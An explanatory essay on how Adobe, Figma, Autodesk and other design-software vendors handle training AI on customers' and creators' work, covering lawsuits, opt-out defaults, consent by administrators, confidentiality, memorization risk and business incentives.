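There may be little dispute that Adobe trained SlimLM on SlimPajama. Particle News' *Adobe sued over alleged use of pirated books to train SlimLM* reports that Adobe's own materials name SlimPajama as the training data and describe it as an open dataset. "Open" means only that anyone can download the dataset, not that the writers agreed to have their books in it.

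Arthur Kleiner followed with a similar suit in February, according to Bloomberg Law's *Adobe Hit With Copyright Suit Over Training AI on Pirated Books* (2026). Lyon and Kleiner combined their claims in April, according to AI Law Wiki's *News April 26 2026* (2026), which also describes a suit by a pension fund that owns Adobe shares. The fund accuses Adobe's chief executive, Shantanu Narayen, and other executives of failing in their duties by letting the company train on copyrighted works.

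Tanzer's suit, filed on 18 May, covers both SlimLM and Nemotron, a family of language models from the chipmaker Nvidia. She alleges that Adobe helped to develop Nemotron using millions of pirated books and built both families of models into products such as Acrobat, its PDF program. She makes the claim about where the Nemotron books came from "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but can't yet show directly.

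By June 2026 Adobe had filed its answer to the combined complaint, and ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Lyon v. Adobe* found "no surprises" in it. An answer is the defendant's early response to each allegation, so it doesn't settle whether the training was lawful.

Authors made further allegations in November in a separate case against Nvidia. Slashdot's *Nvidia Seeded Pirated Books and Shared Them With Adobe, Authors Allege* (2026) relays a report that Nvidia gave pirated books to Adobe as part of a project to extract text from 250 million PDF pages. The authors say Adobe agreed in return to use Nvidia's language models in some products. They again rely on information and belief to claim that their own books were among those shared.

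None of these suits shows that Adobe broke its promise about Firefly, which is a different family of models, and the plaintiffs' claims concern published books rather than customers' private files. The alleged training is consistent with the literal wording of Adobe's commitments. But the suits still matter for trust, because Adobe presented its approach to Firefly as a matter of fairness to creators, and many people would take that as a principle for the whole company. If the plaintiffs are right about SlimPajama, Adobe followed the principle for the product it advertised as ethical and ignored it for a less visible one. That would count against its integrity, in Mayer and colleagues' terms, even if a court found the training legal.

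### Models trained for one customer

Custom models let Adobe train on customers' work without breaking its promise. A customer supplies its own pictures, and Adobe uses them to *fine-tune* a model, which means training an existing model a little further so that it learns a particular subject or style. According to the 2024 answers, the pictures don't go into the general Firefly models that other customers use.

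Disney is the most prominent example. Adobe (2026) announced on 9 November a multi-year alliance with Disney to work on models customized on Disney's characters, environments and visual styles. Adobe builds these models through a service called Firefly Foundry. Walt Disney Imagineering, the division that designs the theme parks, already uses one to turn hand-drawn sketches into finished concept art. Another model generates images that match the look of a particular Disney franchise.

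In a post the same day, Adobe (2026) said the first projects with Disney's film studios would focus on custom models for visual effects and other work done after filming. Adobe and the sports broadcaster ESPN, which Disney controls, will also look for new ways to use ESPN's archive.

Disney would want a custom model because a general model trained without famous characters won't draw them accurately, and Disney wouldn't want everyone to have access to a model trained on them. A custom model can learn what a character looks like from every angle and stay inside the company. Disney also knows exactly which of its works Adobe is training on and why, so its consent is far better informed than that of a photographer who joined a stock site in 2018.

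Still, Disney consented as the owner of the characters. Employers generally own what their staff create at work, so the company can agree to training without asking the artists who drew them. Adobe calls the models "artist-led", which may fairly describe how Disney's teams will use them, but it doesn't show that the artists whose drawings trained the models had a say. A small studio could also fine-tune a model on a former employee's illustrations without asking that person.

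When Adobe fine-tunes a Firefly model for a customer, the new pictures add to the earlier training without replacing it, so any objection to the stock contracts or the Midjourney images also applies to the custom model. The customer also carries the risk for the pictures it adds, because under the 2024 answers, Adobe's indemnity doesn't cover claims that arise from content a customer supplied for custom training. Disney can presumably prove that it owns its characters, but a design agency that has worked for dozens of clients would first have to work out which pictures in its archive it has the right to use.

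## The case for training on customers' work unless they opt out

Adobe trains a custom model on a customer's files only after the customer orders one. Figma, whose software people use to design apps and websites, trains AI on the work of customers on its cheaper plans unless they opt out.

One argument for training on customers' work is that design files contain information that ordinary images lack. A checkout page in Figma consists of named layers, spacing rules and reusable parts such as buttons. A model trained on ordinary images can learn what a checkout page looks like without learning how to build one that a colleague can edit. Salmon (2024), in *Figma launches AI-driven tools with strong privacy focus*, quotes Figma as saying that it needed its own content to teach models "design concepts and patterns, and Figma's internal formats and structure".

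Customers would benefit from the training, because a model trained on how thousands of teams name their layers can do that tedious job for everyone. Figma needs many files for this, and asking permission first would shrink the supply, because many people ignore such requests even when they have no objection.

Figma can also claim to be fairer than developers who collected pictures from the web. It has a contract with its customers and a way to reach them, so it can announce the training in advance and let them refuse. Teams that refuse can keep using the AI features.

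Companies also have a commercial reason to train on customers' work. Figma warns in its annual report to investors, *Form 10-K* (2025), that it may pass up some datasets for ethical, legal or reputational reasons, which could put it at a disadvantage. A less cautious competitor might then build better tools and win over the customers Figma was trying to protect.

### What Figma told customers in 2024

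Figma emailed its customers in June 2024, soon after announcing a test version of AI features in its main design program. It sent the email as a legal notice, so people who had unsubscribed from marketing also received it. Figma's *Updates to our terms for AI* described two settings for each team: one turned the AI features on or off, and the other, called content training, controlled whether Figma could use the team's files to improve its AI. Content training would start on 15 August, which gave customers more than six weeks to decide.

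Figma turned content training on by default for its free Starter plan and its Professional plan, which small teams use, but left it off for Organization and Enterprise, whose larger customers have more bargaining power. Salmon reported that Figma would use nothing from its education or government accounts.

On the other plans, the setting covered most of what people put in a file, including text, images, comments, annotations and layer properties. Figma promised to *de-identify* this material by removing names and other identifying details, and to pool it with other customers' data, though a design can still be recognizable without a name on it. Figma also said that its outside suppliers, including OpenAI, could not train on what customers uploaded.

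Figma had different rules for files that designers publish in the Figma Community, a shared library. Free Community files carry a Creative Commons license that requires anyone reusing them to credit the maker. Figma used these files to improve its search tools but said it didn't use them to train models that generate designs. It kept paid Community files out of AI training. Oddly, someone who gave a template away had a clearer assurance about generative AI than someone who kept the same template in a private Professional team.

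*Figma Case Study*, published by Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes how Figma began building the systems for its AI search in January 2024 and processed "billions of design elements from its production systems" to prepare data for training. But Figma had told customers that it would not train on their content before August. Both accounts can be accurate if those elements came from public files, or if Figma processed private ones only after the start date, but customers can't check which it was.

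A team that turned content training off before 15 August 2024 kept all its work out of Figma's training. For teams that turned it off later, Figma promised to leave out only "new content and edits". If a team finished some screens in September and turned training off in October, the promise didn't cover the September screens. A customer who missed the email therefore couldn't fully correct the mistake by opting out later.

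Figma wrote that customers accepted the new terms by continuing to use the service, "including keeping your files with us". On that wording, even someone who never opened Figma again would have agreed by leaving old files on its servers. Accepting the terms didn't stop customers from turning training off, but they had to know about the setting.

### What had changed by late 2026

The basic arrangement was the same two years later. Figma's privacy policy of 1 September 2026, quoted in *Use of Customer Content to Train AI Models* (2026) by ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, still provides for training on customer content if "Content Training" is on in the administrative settings. Martisiute's *Figma AI Training Opt Out Guide* (2026), updated that month, reports that the setting is still on by default for Starter and Professional teams.

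Figma promised in May 2026 not to train AI on children's personal information, according to ConductAtlas' *AI Content Training Toggle* (2026).

The bigger change is that Figma now builds its own models. When it announced the policy, all its generative features ran on other companies' models, which had not been trained on private Figma files. It still relied mainly on outside models when it wrote its annual report for 2025. On an earnings call in August 2026, its finance chief, Praveer Melwani, told investors that Figma had begun using its own models, "trained on Figma's design corpus", for some of the work done by its AI agent, which carries out design tasks (transcript in Figma, 2026). By November the in-house model's share of the work had doubled, according to EconoTimes' *Figma Expands AI Credits at Current Prices as Shares Fall 7%* (2026).

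This corpus, or body of examples, could contain private files, public files or both. Figma's policy would allow it to include private files from any team that had content training on. A Professional customer who left the setting at its default in 2024 was agreeing to help train models that Figma only planned to build. Two years later, Figma was running its own models, and if the customer had still not changed the setting, their files could be helping to train them.

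These models also make it less clear that every customer gains. Melwani said that for suitable tasks they could match the quality of other models at lower cost and with less delay, which benefits Figma directly. Customers may get part of the saving, and in November Figma gave them more AI credits, the units it uses to meter AI work, without raising prices. But customers don't contribute equally. By the end of July, more than half of the customers paying Figma over $10,000 a year used the agent every week. Many of them are presumably on the larger plans, where training is off by default, so they can use a tool that learned from the work of freelancers and small teams without contributing their own.

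### Autodesk ties the features to the training

Figma at least lets customers refuse training and keep the tools, but Autodesk doesn't offer that choice for a group of features it calls Advanced AI. According to Autodesk's *Manage Advanced AI settings for hubs and projects*, as it stood in June 2026, a single setting controls both whether people can use these features and whether Autodesk may train future Advanced AI on their content, and there is no separate setting for training.

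The setting applies to *hubs*, the shared spaces where firms keep their projects. Autodesk planned to turn it on by default for every project in the hubs that support it. Its instructions show hubs in Forma, its cloud software for architecture and construction, but don't list the products covered. A film studio that uses Autodesk's 3D programs couldn't tell from the instructions whether the setting applied to its work.

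A firm that refuses to let Autodesk train on its work can still use what Autodesk calls Standard AI, including the Autodesk Assistant, although the Assistant can't use Advanced AI in projects that have Advanced AI turned off. Some products also let administrators choose project by project, so an architecture firm could allow training on its plans for a parking garage and refuse it for a military laboratory.

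Autodesk's wording about older work is better for customers than Figma's. Autodesk says that once an administrator turns off Advanced AI, it will not use content in that hub or project for future training, which seems to cover existing files as well as new ones. It won't undo training it has already done.

Autodesk doesn't explain in these instructions why firms that use Advanced AI must also contribute their drawings. The best defense is probably reciprocity. If Advanced AI improves because firms contribute drawings, a firm that uses it without contributing is relying on everyone else. If enough firms did that, Autodesk might not have the data to improve the tools for anyone. Figma accepts this risk by letting customers use its AI without contributing their work, which Autodesk's setting doesn't allow.

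The reciprocity argument is less persuasive when some customers can't contribute. An architect with a confidential commission may have no right to share the drawings, but loses the features anyway. Customers also pay Autodesk for its software, so those who withheld their drawings would still be paying for the tools. Autodesk could instead charge more to firms that want Advanced AI without having their work used for training, and let them decide how much confidentiality is worth to them.

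Tying AI features to training also makes it harder to tell what customers think. A Figma team that knows about content training and leaves it on probably doesn't mind, because it could turn training off without losing anything. An Autodesk customer might object strongly to training and still leave Advanced AI on because the firm needs the features to meet a deadline.

### Whether an administrator can agree for everyone

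At both companies, administrators make the choice on behalf of the people working in an account. ConductAtlas objects that a designer's work may therefore be used for training without the designer's direct consent.

Software companies have a good reason to let employers decide for ordinary employees. The employer usually owns the work, as Disney owns its characters, and already decides where to store it and who may see it. It would be strange if a junior designer could authorize training on their employer's unreleased product, or if 50 designers working on the same file could each make a different choice.

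But designers have interests beyond ownership. Humble, in *Figma AI & Your New Design Title*, urged designers to opt out because holding back their data "might delay the inevitable job loss" that Figma's design generator would cause. One designer's refusal would barely affect that, and even a large number of refusals might not delay it for long. Still, designers have a legitimate reason to care whether their work trains a tool that could replace them, and their employer may have the opposite interest. If the company has content training on, a designer can't follow Humble's advice without persuading an administrator to turn it off.

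An administrator's choice also affects people outside the company. Comments count as customer content, so when a client writes feedback on a freelancer's file, the freelancer's training setting applies to the client's comments too.

### Whether silence counts as agreement

Default consent is most convincing when people are likely to notice they have a choice. Figma deserves some credit for emailing its customers weeks before the training began, but anyone who joined after August 2024 missed that announcement and would have had to learn about the default some other way. The setting isn't prominent either. Bell, in *How to stop Figma using your work to train their AI models*, tells readers to look at the very bottom of the Settings tab in the Admin area.

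Organizations with staff to review software may notice that training is on by default. The University of Notre Dame approves Figma only for public data and tells its users to turn content training off on every account and team. Its notice warns that "Figma trains on all data by default", though training is off by default on the larger plans. The university evidently considered the default unacceptable for its own people and didn't assume they would find the setting unaided.

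When customers sued Figma in 2025, in Khan v. Figma, a spokesperson quoted by LexisNexis said the company doesn't train on customer data "without explicit authorization". That fairly describes what happens when an Enterprise administrator turns the training setting on, but not when a Starter team never opens the settings page. Figma could argue that accepting its terms amounts to authorization, but by that standard customers would explicitly authorize almost any clause in a long contract just by accepting it.

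The spokesperson also said that even with authorization, Figma de-identifies the data and trains on "general patterns" instead of customers' unique ideas. This is an argument that the training does little harm. People generally accept weak consent when little can go wrong, and that may be reasonable for many files. If Figma learns how a bakery arranged the buttons on its order page, the bakery loses very little. The argument is much weaker for work that the customer has promised to keep secret, and Figma's default doesn't distinguish that work from other files.

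Figma could keep the training and avoid most of this dispute by asking each administrator once, with two equally prominent buttons and neither selected in advance. It would lose the files of people who said no, and of people who currently contribute only because they haven't noticed, whose agreement is the hardest to defend.

### A freelancer with a non-disclosure agreement

In November 2024 a freelance designer on Figma's Professional plan starts work on an app for a bank's new, unannounced savings account. The designer has signed an agreement not to share the bank's information with outsiders without permission or use it for anything except the project. The Figma file contains the account's name and interest rate, and the bank's staff comment on the screens.

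The bank has agreed to the designer working in Figma, which addresses the car designer's worry on Adobe's forum about who receives the files. But permission to store a file with Figma isn't clearly permission to train on it. Training is a particular problem if the agreement limits use as well as disclosure, because improving Figma's AI is not part of designing the bank's app.

Content training is on because the designer has never opened the AI settings. Only the designer, as the team's administrator, can turn it off. The bank owns the secrets but has no setting to turn training off itself.

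In January the designer reads that training is on by default and turns it off. Figma's promise now covers new screens and any edits to old ones, but not the screens finished in December. Deleting those wouldn't help if a model had already learned from them, and the designer has no easy way to find out whether one had. The designer must now decide whether to tell the bank that its screens may have been used for training.

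Figma's safeguards, which include removing the bank's name and pooling the file with many others, should make it unlikely that another customer would see the interest rate. But if the agreement forbids the use itself, the designer could still be in breach even if the rate stays secret. A court might award the bank little or nothing without evidence of harm, but the bank could stop hiring the designer, which would matter more to most freelancers.

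Figma is better placed than the designer to prevent this mistake, although the designer made the promise and, as someone who earns a living from confidential work, was responsible for checking the tools. Figma knows that professionals use the Professional plan and could protect all of them by changing one default, whereas thousands of freelancers would each have to find the same setting. A default should suit the people who don't notice it. Being opted in against their wishes can do them lasting damage, and they would lose nothing by being opted out because they keep the AI features either way.

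The designer can avoid the problem on the next job in two ways. If the bank has an Enterprise account, the designer can work inside it, where training is off by default and the bank's administrator decides whether to turn it on. Otherwise, the designer can create a separate Figma team for confidential clients and turn training off before adding any files, because each team has its own setting.

An architect who signed a similar agreement would have a harder time with Autodesk. If the product allowed a choice for each project, the architect could turn Advanced AI off to protect the client's drawings from future training. But the architect would then have to finish the job without those features, perhaps while competing with firms whose clients didn't require confidentiality.

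## Whether good AI features need customers' work

Figma says it needs content from its own platform to teach models how people build designs. If that is true, a default that protected every freelancer would leave customers with worse tools. But if public, purchased or artificial files would work as well, Figma is putting confidential work at risk for little benefit.

Whether a feature needs customers' work depends on what it does. A model that generates pictures from text can learn from finished pictures, and stock libraries hold millions of them. But a model that splits a poster into editable layers needs examples of how people put posters together, and people publish far fewer of those.

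### What a finished image leaves out

When a designer exports a poster as an ordinary image, the program flattens it into a grid of colored dots. According to *UniWorld-Design* (2026), a paper from Peking University and the company Rabbitpre AI, this erases the record of which objects the poster contains, how they stack and what lies hidden behind them. Professional files contain a lot of this information. *PSDesigner* (2026) describes a collection of Photoshop files that average about 48 layers each. Some of these layers hold no picture and only adjust the colors of the layers below.

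A Figma file also contains *components*, such as a button that a team defines once and reuses everywhere, and *constraints*, which keep the button in place when the screen changes size. This information has to be cleaned up before a model can use it. *Figma2Code* (2026), which started from about 2,100 public Figma files, found the raw data extremely verbose and full of properties that only Figma's editor uses.

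In computer-aided design (CAD), the valuable part of a design is its construction history, the steps that produced the final shape. An engineer might draw a rectangle, thicken it into a plate, cut two holes and round the corners. Anyone with that history can change the plate's thickness and let the program rebuild the rest. Ataei, Askari and colleagues (2026) write in *Zero-to-CAD* that the large public 3D collections hold mostly final shapes without this history, and that most professional design data is locked in proprietary formats. They work in the research division of Autodesk, one of the companies with access to such data.

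Edit histories and rejected versions also show a designer's judgment. A published checkout page shows only the final layout, but the design file may contain last week's version, where the total price was hard to find in small print, and the change that fixed it.

### How one poster becomes training data

Suppose a designer makes a festival poster in Photoshop. It has a night sky, a hill, a cyclist riding in front of the hill, and a title. The method in *UniWorld-Design* would turn it into training examples like this:

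1. Software extracts every layer. A model that can read images helps to group related ones, so that a dozen layers of shading become a single cyclist.
2. The software arranges the groups in a tree. The poster divides into sky, hill, cyclist and title, and the cyclist divides into rider and bicycle.
3. The tree supplies three exercises. The model has to split the flat poster into its four main layers, split the cyclist into rider and bicycle, and pull out the title while leaving everything else together.

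The designer's file contains the correct answer to each exercise, including the part of the hill hidden behind the cyclist. Someone with only the exported image could cut out the cyclist but would have to invent that part of the hill.

*OmniPSD* (2025) uses a simpler exercise, in which the model sees an image, its extracted foreground and the remaining background. Its developers collected more than 200,000 Photoshop files by professional designers from online repositories. Developers can therefore get real project files without using a vendor's private storage.

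If on Tuesday the designer moved an unreadable title from the hill to the sky, Monday's and Tuesday's versions would make another example. A developer could train a model to score Tuesday's version higher, then use the scores to improve a poster generator.

### The gains so far

*UniWorld-Design* compares its layer-splitting model with an earlier one, Qwen-Image-Layered, on 512 graphic designs that the new model had not trained on. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average color error in each layer fell from 0.201 to 0.126. The overlap between predicted and actual layer shapes rose from 0.545 to 0.733. The new model also produced fewer blank layers, though its edges were less clean.

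These gains are large, but they can't show what the project files contributed, because both models were trained on real Photoshop files. The new model also accepts a written description of each layer, which the older one doesn't. Its developers say the better backgrounds are what they would expect from training on complete objects, but acknowledge that they didn't isolate that effect.

Training on real files plausibly helps. *Qwen-Image-Layered* (2025) collected them because earlier artificial or simple datasets typically lacked complex layouts and semitransparent layers. However, *From Inpainting to Layer Decomposition* (2025) describes a layer-separation model trained on 100,000 examples built entirely from public sources. Those examples had only one to three foreground objects each, so they are a poor substitute for a 48-layer file.

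The best evidence for the value of edits comes from Apple. In *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025) asked 21 professional designers to spend about an hour each improving AI-made screens. The designers chose one screen from each pair, wrote comments, marked up areas, and revised some screens in a design program.

The researchers then judged the resulting pairs without knowing which screen the designers preferred. They agreed with the designers' simple choices 49.2% of the time, no better than chance, and with the designers' own revisions 76.1% of the time. They then used each kind of feedback to fine-tune a model that writes interface code. The 1,063 simple choices made the model slightly worse, while 64 revisions improved it. The 181 marked-up screens worked best, perhaps because there were more of them than revisions. A newer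 open model fine-tuned with the marked-up screens beat GPT-5, then a leading OpenAI model, in blind comparisons.

Six members of the research team were the judges, so an independent test would be more convincing. Still, the study supports Figma's view that designers' corrections contain something models don't get from finished work. It also weakens the argument for taking those corrections by default, because 21 people who gave informed consent supplied enough of them to make a difference.

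A vendor could afford to buy more revisions. Each took 3.45 minutes on average, so 10,000 would take about 575 hours and cost $57,500 at an assumed $100 an hour. Quick fixes to AI-made screens can't replace months of work on a real product, though. Wu and colleagues thought professional designs might produce a stronger model, but they avoided using them, partly because of confidentiality. A vendor could pay for those designs too, by asking clients to release old projects.

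### Artificial construction histories

At Autodesk, Ataei and colleagues tried to do without any real construction histories. They had a language model generate descriptions of mechanical parts, such as a bracket with two holes, and write a program to construct each one. Software ran each program, checked that it made a single valid solid, and returned any error to the model for another attempt. Only 22.3% of the designs passed on the first attempt, but after about a week on otherwise idle computers, the researchers had 999,633 construction histories.

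They used these to fine-tune a small model that looks at eight pictures of a part and writes a program to build it. The table compares it with the same model before fine-tuning and with GPT-5.2, a much more general OpenAI model. Success means the program ran. Overlap measures how closely the resulting shape matched the original, with 1 as a perfect match. It counts only successful programs.

| Model | Success on artificial parts | Overlap | Success on human-designed parts | Overlap |
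|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Small model, fine-tuned | 82.1% | 0.747 | 61.0% | 0.377 |
| Small model, before fine-tuning | 6.6% | 0.184 | 5.4% | 0.131 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning setting | 72.2% | 0.485 | 66.2% | 0.344 |

The small model learned something useful about real parts from artificial histories. But its overlap score on human-designed parts was about half its score on artificial ones, and its advantage over GPT-5.2 nearly vanished. If failed programs count as zero, both models average about 0.23 on human-designed parts. GPT-5.2, which was not trained on the artificial set, also did worse on human-designed parts, so they are probably harder for any model. Training on real histories might still close some of the gap between the small model's two scores.

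*GenCAD-3D* (2025) supports combining artificial and real data. It found that artificial data worked well for training the earlier parts of the system, but that the final model performed best when trained on real data. One component learned poorly from artificial shapes, which the developers suspected were too unlike real ones. Real designs need not be confidential, so these results support using human-made designs but don't settle where a vendor should get them.

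Ataei and colleagues didn't train a matching model on real histories because, they explain, the existing human-made collections cover too few operations for a fair comparison. Autodesk could presumably assemble a better collection with customers' permission. The reciprocity argument for its Advanced AI setting is that the tools improve because firms contribute drawings, and that benefit will remain unmeasured until someone runs the comparison.

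### Image generators without customers' files

Developers can build usable models for ordinary pictures from licensed work. Freepik, a stock-image company, and its partner Fal.ai trained F Lite on 80 million images from Freepik's library. Freepik's *F Lite* describes the model as strong in illustration but reports that photographs can lack fine texture, complex scenes can have defects, and text in images is often wrong. Freepik attributes these problems mainly to limited computing power and data, so they can't be blamed on licensing alone. ETCentric's *Freepik Introduces a Responsibly Trained AI Image Generator* repeats TechCrunch's observation that Freepik doesn't claim to beat the leading generators.

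*oboro* (2025) is more optimistic. It reports that a model trained on copyright-cleared data matched competing models while using one-fiftieth as many images, and it credits a new architecture. The developers had planned to train a second version on anime studios' own material, but the studios and other parties needed more time to agree on rights. Asking permission therefore delayed access to the most relevant work, as Figma might expect, though the developers could still train on licensed illustrations instead.

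A dataset described as "open" may not be licensed for training. In *MONET* (2026), Aubin, Quintana and colleagues trained a competitive image generator on a public collection of 103.8 million images, but about 64.8 million of those came from two web-crawled datasets. The researchers say their filters don't amount to legal clearance, so their result is weak evidence that licensed images are enough to train a competitive model. A better source might be CommonCanvas, which *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes as about 70 million images under Creative Commons licenses.

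None of these models used a vendor's private customer files, and customers who only want to generate a picture may never need a model that did. Layered design is different, but public material for it is also growing. *CANVAS* (2025) includes 3,327 designs from the Figma Community with their underlying structure. *FolioWeaver* (2026) combines existing layered datasets with new scenes that cover interfaces, illustrations, photographs and 3D images.

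### What the vendors' products show

Figma was able to launch AI features before it had permission to train on private work. Its first generative tools ran on outside models, and Salmon reported that the company fine-tuned its search on public Community files. AWS's *Figma uses Amazon SageMaker AI to accelerate innovation* says the AI Search models were ready by the end of April 2024, more than three months before content training was due to start.

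Training on private files might still improve those features. At Figma's 2026 conference, chief executive Dylan Field said leading models still lacked an understanding of aesthetics and struggled with simple layout tasks. According to The Decoder's *Figma bets on human judgment at Config 2026*, Field also said most models Figma had trained were small and meant to improve efficiency. That suggests at least some of the benefit was lower running costs rather than better designs.

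Figma could settle much of the argument by training one model on public and purchased files, training another on the same files plus customers' private work, and asking designers to judge the results blind. Figma, Autodesk and Adobe have published no such comparison. LexisNexis quoted Figma's assurance that it learns "general patterns." A large paid sample might contain the same patterns, which is a reason to doubt that Figma needs everyone's files.

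### Models can reproduce what they learn from

Training on private files also creates a risk that someone else will see part of them. Researchers call it *memorization* when a model stores a training example closely enough to reproduce it. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) notes that generative models can produce exact or nearly exact copies of some training examples.

Small datasets make copying more likely. *A Minimal Masked Diffusion Language Model as an Associative Memory* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers trained image models on collections of different sizes, hid up to 95% of the pieces of a training image and tested whether the models could fill them in. Models trained on the smaller collections rebuilt the image accurately. They also produced close copies of training images when generating from scratch, and the share of copies rose as the collection shrank.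 These were research models, so the 95% figure does not estimate how often a Figma or Autodesk product would leak a design.

Having millions of files gives a vendor some protection against memorization, but design files have other features that could encourage it. *TACO* (2026) explains that repeated examples carry more weight during training, and that specific captions can strengthen the link between an image and the words that retrieve it. A company may put the same logo in thousands of Figma files and give the logo's layer a distinctive name. Saved versions of one screen are also near-duplicates.

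Removing duplicates should reduce memorization, but deleting identical files isn't enough. Aubin and colleagues found that a simple image fingerprint missed cropped or flipped copies, and used a second detector to remove another 5.22 million near-duplicates. Even then, a model may memorize just one area of an image, so a generated screen could have a new layout and still contain a client's unreleased icon. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) cites research that found such partial copying harder to detect and prevent than copying a whole image.

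A model can produce a lookalike without having memorized a customer's file. In July 2024 Figma withdrew its Make Design feature after it produced a near copy of Apple's Weather app. According to Forrester's *Software Design Gets An AI Infusion From Figma*, Figma blamed too little variety in the designs it had used to train the model. But according to AppleInsider's *Figma's AI duplication of Apple designs due to a lack of vetting*, a post on Figma's blog said the feature combined off-the-shelf models with design elements that Figma hadn't vetted properly. Keeping customers' files out of training would prevent a model from memorizing an unpublished app, but if the blog post is right, it wouldn't have prevented the Weather copy.

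### What de-identification leaves behind

In the earlier example of the freelancer's savings app, Figma could delete the bank's name, the designer's name and the email addresses in the comments before training. The screens might still show an unusual way of rounding up purchases into savings, in the bank's familiar colors. An employee of a rival bank could work out whose app it was, and the idea would be valuable even to someone who couldn't identify the bank.

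Style can identify people as well. *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (2025) studies how to tell, from an AI-generated image alone, which artist was named in the prompt. Tracing a de-identified design file is a different task, but both rely on the fact that a picture can point to a person without containing a name.

Thorough de-identification also removes some of what makes the files useful. A model learns to name layers from existing layer names, which may mention a client or an unreleased product. Figma could replace them with generic labels, but then the model would learn less about how designers name things. Figma hasn't published a test of how often people can still recognize a design after de-identification, so customers can't judge how much it protects them.

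### Taking one customer's work out again

A trained model doesn't keep a customer's work as a separate file that can be deleted. Each training example slightly changes many of the model's internal numbers, and later examples change the same numbers again. The surest way to remove the work's influence is to retrain the model from the beginning without it.

Retraining a model can be expensive. Freepik trained F Lite on 64 high-end chips for two months, or roughly 90,000 chip-hours, which it describes as less computing power than a typical flagship model gets. No vendor would repeat that each time an individual customer opted out. Autodesk tells customers who turn off Advanced AI that it won't retrain its models for them.

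Vendors could still limit how long withdrawn work influences their models. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model only has to repeat the fine-tuning, which is much shorter than the original training. AWS says Figma ran more than 10,000 training jobs in 2025, so Figma could leave withdrawn files out of later jobs and retire the older models on a published schedule. It would need to record which files went into each model.

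Developers can also try to stop a model from reproducing what it memorized. The method in *You Don't Need All That Attention* does this by changing how the model generates an image, though memorized information may remain in the model. This could keep the bank's screens from appearing in a stranger's project, but it wouldn't help the freelancer whose agreement prohibited using them for training.

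## How customers, revenue and ownership shape the decision

Any of the vendors discussed so far could offer generative AI. Those that can't afford to train a model could add one built by another company, as Celsys planned to do in 2022. Differences in customers, sources of revenue and control help explain why the vendors chose differently.

Each vendor decides whether to sell generative features and whether to train on customers' private files. How a vendor earns money is a fairly good guide to the first decision but a poor guide to the second.

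The policies in the table are as they stood in 2026, unless another date appears.

| Vendor | Main users | Source of revenue | Owner or governing body | Where files are stored | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe | Designers, photographers, video editors, businesses | Subscriptions and AI credits | Listed US company | User's disk or Adobe's cloud | Sells generative AI; trains it on stock submissions but not private files |
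| Figma | Teams that build apps and websites | Subscriptions and AI credits | US company, listed since July 2025 | Figma's servers | Sells generative AI; trains on cheaper plans unless customers opt out |
| Canva | Marketers, small businesses, the general public | Subscriptions, with a free version | Founder-led company, private when it bought Affinity | Canva's servers; user's disk for Affinity | Sells generative AI; promised in 2023 to train on private designs only with permission |
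| Autodesk | Architects, engineers, film studios | Subscriptions | Listed US company | User's disk or Autodesk's cloud | Ties its Advanced AI features to training, with both on by default |
| Savage Interactive (Procreate) | Illustrators | One-time purchases | Private company led by a founder | User's iPad or iPhone | No generative AI; no access to users' art |
| Celsys | Comic artists, illustrators | One-time purchases and subscriptions | Company listed in Tokyo when it cancelled its image generator | User's disk or Celsys's cloud | No image generator; promised in 2022 not to use data without consent |
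| Krita | Digital painters | Donations and app-store sales | Krita Foundation and contributors | User's disk | No generative AI; no collection of artwork |
| Blender | 3D artists | Donations from people and companies | Blender Foundation and contributors | User's disk | No generative AI planned |

Adobe, Figma, Canva and Autodesk all sell generative AI, charge subscriptions and store customers' files. Savage Interactive, Krita and Blender do none of these things with their main programs. Celsys is the exception, because it sells subscriptions and stores files but refuses to add an image generator. Since subscriptions and cloud storage usually come together, comparing these eight vendors can't separate the effects of the two.

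### Large customers get better terms

In its annual report for 2025, Figma says that anyone can sign up and pay through its website, while its sales staff deal directly with bigger customers. A bank with hundreds of designers can ask for changes to the contract before it signs, but a freelancer who buys online has to accept the standard terms or use another product.

Figma has good reason to listen to the bank. At the end of 2025, 1,405 customers were each paying it more than $100,000 a year, according to Zacks (2026). That comes to at least $140 million a year, about an eighth of the roughly $1.1 billion in revenue that Fortune (2026) reported for 2025. If a freelancer pays $200 a year, losing one of these customers costs Figma at least as much as losing 500 freelancers.

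Large organizations also employ people to check contracts for problems. Figma warns investors that these customers' internal approval requirements can delay or prevent their staff from using its software. A training default that a freelancer never notices could delay a large sale while the customer's lawyers review it. In 2024, the year it introduced content training, Figma launched an add-on called Governance+, which gives organizations tighter control over their data. The company says its most security-focused customers had asked for this.

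This fits Figma's decision to leave training off by default on its two larger plans. Customers on those plans probably have the files Figma would most like to use, because big product teams maintain elaborate libraries of reusable components. If Figma had based its defaults on which files were most useful, it might have done the reverse. Adobe's defaults for content analysis also protect organizations more than individuals.

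Bargaining power doesn't explain every exemption. Figma also exempted education accounts in 2024, even though students and teachers get free plans and so have no spending to withdraw. Student privacy laws are a more likely reason.

Autodesk is harder to explain this way. It sells to large architecture and engineering firms that could bargain as hard as Figma's customers, but it planned to turn on Advanced AI, and the training that comes with it, for every project in supported hubs. Some customers may have a different arrangement, because Autodesk's instructions list a status for accounts where Advanced AI is off and administrators can't turn it on. Autodesk doesn't explain which accounts have this status. Possible reasons for it include negotiated contracts and rules about government work. If contracts are the reason, large firms can get protection privately, while smaller firms have to find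 the setting.

### One-time purchases and cloud AI fit badly together

A vendor pays for computing each time someone generates a picture on its servers. Savage Interactive sells Procreate for a one-time payment, so if the app offered this, an artist who bought it years ago and generated 50 pictures a day would keep costing the company money. The company could charge separately for AI, but part of Procreate's appeal is that customers pay only once.

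A subscription vendor can recover the cost every month, and AI credits let it charge heavy users more. Figma introduced credits in 2025 and planned to start enforcing credit limits and selling extra credits in March 2026. In August 2026 Figma told investors it was confident in "the AI consumption opportunity ahead".

Figma also has a defensive reason to sell AI. It charges for each *seat*, or person with access to its paid tools. Suppose a company pays for ten designers' seats and AI lets six designers do the same work. Figma would lose the revenue from four seats unless it earned as much from the remaining six designers' use of AI. In its annual report, Figma warns that customers may buy fewer seats even as they produce more. Savage Interactive has less to fear because the artists who own Procreate have already paid for it.

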